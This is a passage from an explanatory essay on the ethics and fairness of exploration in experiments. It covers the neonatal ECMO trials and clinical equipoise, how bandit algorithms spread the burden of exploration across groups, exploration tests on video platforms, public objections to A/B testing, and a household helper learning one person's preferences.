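Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, tried a related design that nobody had used in a clinical study before. They were testing ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body so that the lungs can rest. Their patients were newborns with failing lungs, whose chance of dying with conventional treatment they put at 80% or more. They felt obliged to run a randomised trial but didn't want to withhold a possibly lifesaving treatment from every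 second infant. Their method, "randomised play-the-winner", works like drawing balls from an urn:

1. Start with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment.
2. For each infant, draw a ball at random, give that treatment and put the ball back.
3. If the infant survives, add a ball for the same treatment. If not, add one for the other treatment.
4. After adding ten balls of one kind, stop drawing and give everyone that treatment.

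The first infant got ECMO and survived. The second got conventional treatment and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, and every later draw was ECMO. All eleven infants who received ECMO initially survived, but three died later.

The design protected the infants in the trial. Suppose ECMO always works and conventional treatment always fails. Each infant's result then adds an ECMO ball, and on average only about two of the first ten infants get conventional treatment, instead of the five expected with equal odds. But in 36% of such trials, at most one infant would get conventional treatment. Bartlett and colleagues thought afterwards that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. With three pairs, an average of three infants would get conventional treatment, and the chance of at most one getting it would fall to 13%.

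Splitting patients unevenly also makes a trial less precise. If results vary equally in both groups, the uncertainty about the difference between them depends on 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. This is 0.33 for twelve patients split evenly and 1.09 if they are split eleven to one, which is about as imprecise as a trial of four patients split evenly. Adaptive allocation can also mislead if the patients change during the trial. If later patients are healthier and most of them get the leading treatment, that treatment will look better than it is.

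### Clinical equipoise

Critics pointed out that the one infant on conventional treatment had been the sickest in the trial. Another hospital had reported that all 15 of its infants with a similar condition survived on a modified form of ventilation. A group at two Harvard hospitals decided that the evidence didn't justify routine use of ECMO, which is invasive and might cause bleeding in the brain (Ware, 1989, *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*). They ran a second trial, assigning infants evenly between the two treatments until one group had four deaths and then giving everyone the other treatment.

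Four of the ten infants on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO. Of the next 20 infants, who all received ECMO, one died. Conventional treatment did much better than expected from 1982 and 1983, when 11 of 13 comparable infants at the same hospitals had died. The older figures may have exaggerated the benefit of ECMO, though with groups this small the difference could be chance. Ware also noted that an ordinary trial would have needed only ten infants in each group. The researchers had avoided that design because eight or more infants on conventional treatment might have died, but their own design also gave ten infants conventional treatment.

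In a comment published with the article, the statistician Donald Berry argued that the earlier evidence was already ample and that it had been unethical to assign any more infants to conventional treatment. Ware calculated that after 19 infants, the probability that ECMO was better was 89% ignoring all earlier evidence and over 99% including the hospitals' own records. He agreed that further random assignment would have been hard to justify at that point, but he and Berry disagreed about whether it should have started.

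The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman had proposed a standard for such cases in 1987. Ware describes equipoise as genuine uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. A doctor can lose this uncertainty after a few striking results, long before the results would convince anyone else. Freedman therefore argued that a trial can continue as long as there is clinical equipoise, meaning that the expert community hasn't reached a consensus, even if the doctors running the trial are no longer neutral.

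Experts disagreed fiercely about ECMO in 1985, so the Harvard trial arguably met this standard when it began. But disagreement among other doctors is little comfort to parents who want the best chance for their own child. In both trials, the researchers sought consent only from the parents of infants assigned to ECMO. Bartlett and colleagues argued that this spared families the guilt of having chosen the wrong treatment. But parents of infants assigned to conventional treatment had no say in whether their child took part. ECMO later became standard practice for newborns, according to *The Story of ECMO*, so most of the infants who benefited from the trials were born after them.

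### Who does the exploring

Software companies run far more experiments than hospitals, usually with much less at stake. According to Meyer, in *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study*, Google was running over 10,000 a year by 2016, and someone using Bing was taking part in about fifteen on any given day. Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, raised the problem of systems that experiment on their own, including in transport and healthcare. They applied three principles from research ethics: respect people's autonomy, minimise the risk to them and distribute that risk fairly. An algorithm designed only to keep total regret low does nothing to ensure that the risk is distributed fairly.

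In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) describe exploration as a burden that future users place on the current one, who would rather have whatever looks best now. In their main example, a program sends each driver over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can use only the top bridge. Of the minority, one in twenty can use either bridge, and the rest can use only the bottom one.

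The program follows an optimistic rule like UCB, so it tends to send these flexible drivers over the bridge it has less data on. This is the bottom one, because the majority's journeys provide plenty of data on the top one. If the top bridge is better, the minority's regret grows as √T over T journeys, whereas it would have stayed below a fixed limit if the program had served the minority alone. If the bottom bridge is better, the majority's presence helps the minority. Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always come close to the better of the minority's two results, with and without the majority.

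However, the harm in this example is small. With a million journeys, each worth about 0.5, the bridges differ in value by only 0.001 per journey. Even if all of the roughly 2,500 flexible drivers took the wrong bridge, they would lose only 2.5 between them. The example shows that extra data can hurt a group, but it doesn't show that the harm is often large.

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, showed that minimizing total regret can put the whole burden of exploration on one group. Suppose group A has options worth 0 and 0.5, and group B has the same worthless option and one worth 0.7. Somebody has to try the worthless option often enough to rule it out. Each try loses 0.5 if A makes it and 0.7 if B does, so the total loss is lowest if A makes every try and B benefits from what A learns.

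Baek and Farias use the Nash bargaining solution as a fairer rule. A group's gain is how much less it loses under a shared plan than it would by learning alone, and the rule maximises the sum of the logarithms of these gains. A plan that leaves any group with no gain gets the worst possible score. The table shows the long-run losses in this example as multiples of log T, assuming individual results have a standard deviation of 1.

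| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Lowest total loss | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Nash bargaining | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |

Under the plan with the lowest total, A gains nothing from sharing what it learns. The bargain raises the total by about 10% in the long run. In Baek and Farias's simulation of 3,000 rounds, it raised the total by 4.7%.

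They also applied the rule to records of 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose can vary tenfold between people. They divided the patients into three groups by race and calculated how much each group would gain by sharing what it learned with the others.

| Group | Gain with lowest total loss | Gain with Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| A | 23.7 | 25.6 |
| B | 69.2 | 49.4 |
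| C | 7.6 | 24.6 |
| All patients | 100.4 | 99.6 |

Group C's gain more than tripled, while the total fell by less than 1%. When Baek and Farias grouped patients by age instead, the total fell by 6%. They calculated these results from existing records, so no patient received a dose chosen this way. The bargain is fair only relative to what each group would have lost alone. Group A loses nothing to exploration under it, while group C still loses more than the other two combined.

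Sometimes nobody has to bear this burden. Raghavan and colleagues proved that if users vary enough, a program that always picks what looks best for the current user does almost as well as any other method, and the harm to the minority nearly disappears. The differences between users provide the comparisons that the program would otherwise have to arrange. The bridge example doesn't meet this condition, because it has only three kinds of driver.

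### Getting people to explore willingly

A program that only makes recommendations can't force anyone to explore. Suppose café 1 is equally likely to be worth 6 or 2 to every customer, and café 2 is equally likely to be worth 7 or 0. The averages are 4 and 3.5, so the first customer picks café 1 and tells the program what it was worth. If it was worth 6, a second customer who knew this would go there too, as would everyone after her, and nobody would find out whether café 2 is worth 7.

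The program can avoid this by withholding the first report. It sends the second customer to café 2 whenever café 1 was worth 2, and also 60% of the time when café 1 was worth 6. She can't tell which value café 1 had. Following the advice gains her 1.5 on average in the first case and loses her 2.5 in the second. Weighted by how likely each case is, the gain and the loss are both 0.75, so she has no reason to ignore the advice.

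Baek and Farias cite Kremer and others on encouraging users to explore by controlling what they know, and Frazier and others on paying them to explore. In the café example, a fully informed customer would want at least 2.5 to give up a café worth 6. Payment compensates the person who takes the risk, whereas controlling what she knows works only by hiding something from her, as when the helper removed the label from the stale ham sandwich. Raghavan and colleagues add that such incentives tend to make a system perform worse and depend on assumptions about how people behave.

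### What exploration costs on video platforms

Video platforms have measured what exploration does to their users. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) measured the burden and the benefit separately in a four-week test on Facebook Watch. For some users, about 6% of the videos they saw were exploratory ones from creators who were new to them. Separately, some users got recommendations from a model trained on data from this exploration. The table shows how engagement changed compared with users who got neither.

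| | Model trained without exploration data | Model trained with exploration data |
|---|---|---|
| No exploratory videos | baseline | +0.28% |
| Exploratory videos | −0.53% | no significant change |

The users in the top right benefited from the exploratory videos that other people had put up with. Those who got both the videos and the better model broke about even on engagement and formed 3.5% more lasting connections with creators. The burden was small here, and a platform could offset it by giving the better model to the people who saw the exploratory videos.

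Ordinary tests can miss a further benefit of exploration, because if it helps a good new video find an audience, the platform will soon recommend that video to the comparison group too. To avoid this, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, divided both the users and the videos on a large short-video platform, so that each group of users saw only its own share of the videos. Reserving some slots for new and little-known videos increased the number that later became popular by about 50% over three months.

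Su and colleagues tested whether a larger choice matters to users by hiding a random part of the catalogue from some of them for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the gap widened over time. This makes a long-term benefit plausible, but hiding existing videos isn't quite the same as discovering new ones. They also estimated satisfaction using a model that predicts survey answers.

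Dividing the catalogue in this way has its own drawback. In a test reported by *The Price of Isolation* (2026), viewers who could see new posts from only 10% of creators finished 19% fewer new posts than viewers who could see them from 70%. They watched slightly more established content instead.

Engagement can also rise when users are worse off. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a platform that tried to get people to bed by showing them videos of celebrities telling them to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and overall use stayed higher for weeks afterwards, which is a success by the usual measures. Luo and colleagues concluded that the videos had worked as accidental exploration, because the recommender learned that many users liked celebrity content and gave them more of it.

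### Objecting to the comparison

Many people dislike experiments even when the risk is low. In 2019 Meyer and others reported 16 studies in which people judged policies in areas such as healthcare and poverty reduction. Participants often objected to a randomised comparison of two policies but accepted applying either one to everyone without a test. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* calls this the "A/B illusion".

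The Petrie-Flom Center (2015) gives the example of a chief executive who wonders whether employees would save more if a letter told them what their colleagues save. If she sends the letter to everyone, she will never know its effect. If she sends it to a random half, she can find out, but employees may be outraged that she experimented on them. Similarly, *Terracotta*, which describes a tool for classroom research, points out that a teacher who tries a new method on a whole class exposes students to the same risk of worse teaching as a controlled experiment would.

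Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied that averages can suggest an illusion where none exists. Suppose half of the people rate policy A at 5 and policy B at 1, and the other half do the reverse. Both policies average 3. If everyone rates the experiment as low as the policy they like less, it averages 1, even though nobody objects to the comparison itself. Heck, Meyer and others responded in 2020 by having the same people rate both policies and the experiment. Many still rated the experiment below the policy they liked less.

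Some of these people may have overlooked the risk of an untested policy, but others may have had a reason unrelated to risk. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* lists objections that the political scientist Stéphane Baele collected, including that randomisation treats equal people unequally and that experiments without consent use people as means. Someone could hold both views and still accept a policy that applies to everyone.

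### When the question is one person's taste

Clinical equipoise depends on a community of experts whose disagreement shows that a question is still open. No such community exists for how one person likes her desk arranged. She is the expert and may already know the answer, so the question isn't in clinical equipoise just because a helper who hasn't asked her doesn't know it.

The simpler idea of genuine uncertainty carries over better. If a helper thinks its owner is equally likely to prefer layout A or layout B, it can use whichever will teach it more, and she loses nothing on average. But if it is 70% sure she prefers A, then in the earlier desk example A is worth an average of 4 a day to her and B is worth −4. Using B to gather information that would help other people would leave her 8 a day worse off on average.

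What a helper learns about one owner's tastes also helps other people less than a medical result helps later patients. Suppose 70% of owners prefer the same layout, but the helper doesn't know which one. Its first guess for a new owner is worth 0 on average. Once it has learned what 25 owners prefer, the layout most of them chose will be the one most owners prefer about 98% of the time, so its first guess for the next owner is worth nearly 4 on average. To raise that to the full 10, the helper has to learn the next owner's own preference, which it can learn only from her.

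The better guess even makes some people worse off. An owner in the 30% minority used to have an even chance of getting the right layout on the first morning. Now she will almost certainly get the wrong one, so the average value to her falls from 0 to nearly −10. Almost every infant with failing lungs stood to gain from a correct answer about ECMO. But someone with unusual tastes may put up with a helper's early experiments and then get worse help because of what it learned from everyone else.

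A helper that serves many people could ask for volunteers instead. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) describes a recommender that lets users choose whether to explore. In tests, 38% to 73% of simulated users preferred the exploratory recommendations, depending on the setup. If real people are similar, a platform might find plenty of volunteers. But volunteers would probably enjoy novelty more than other users, so a helper that learned only from them could misjudge what everyone else wants.
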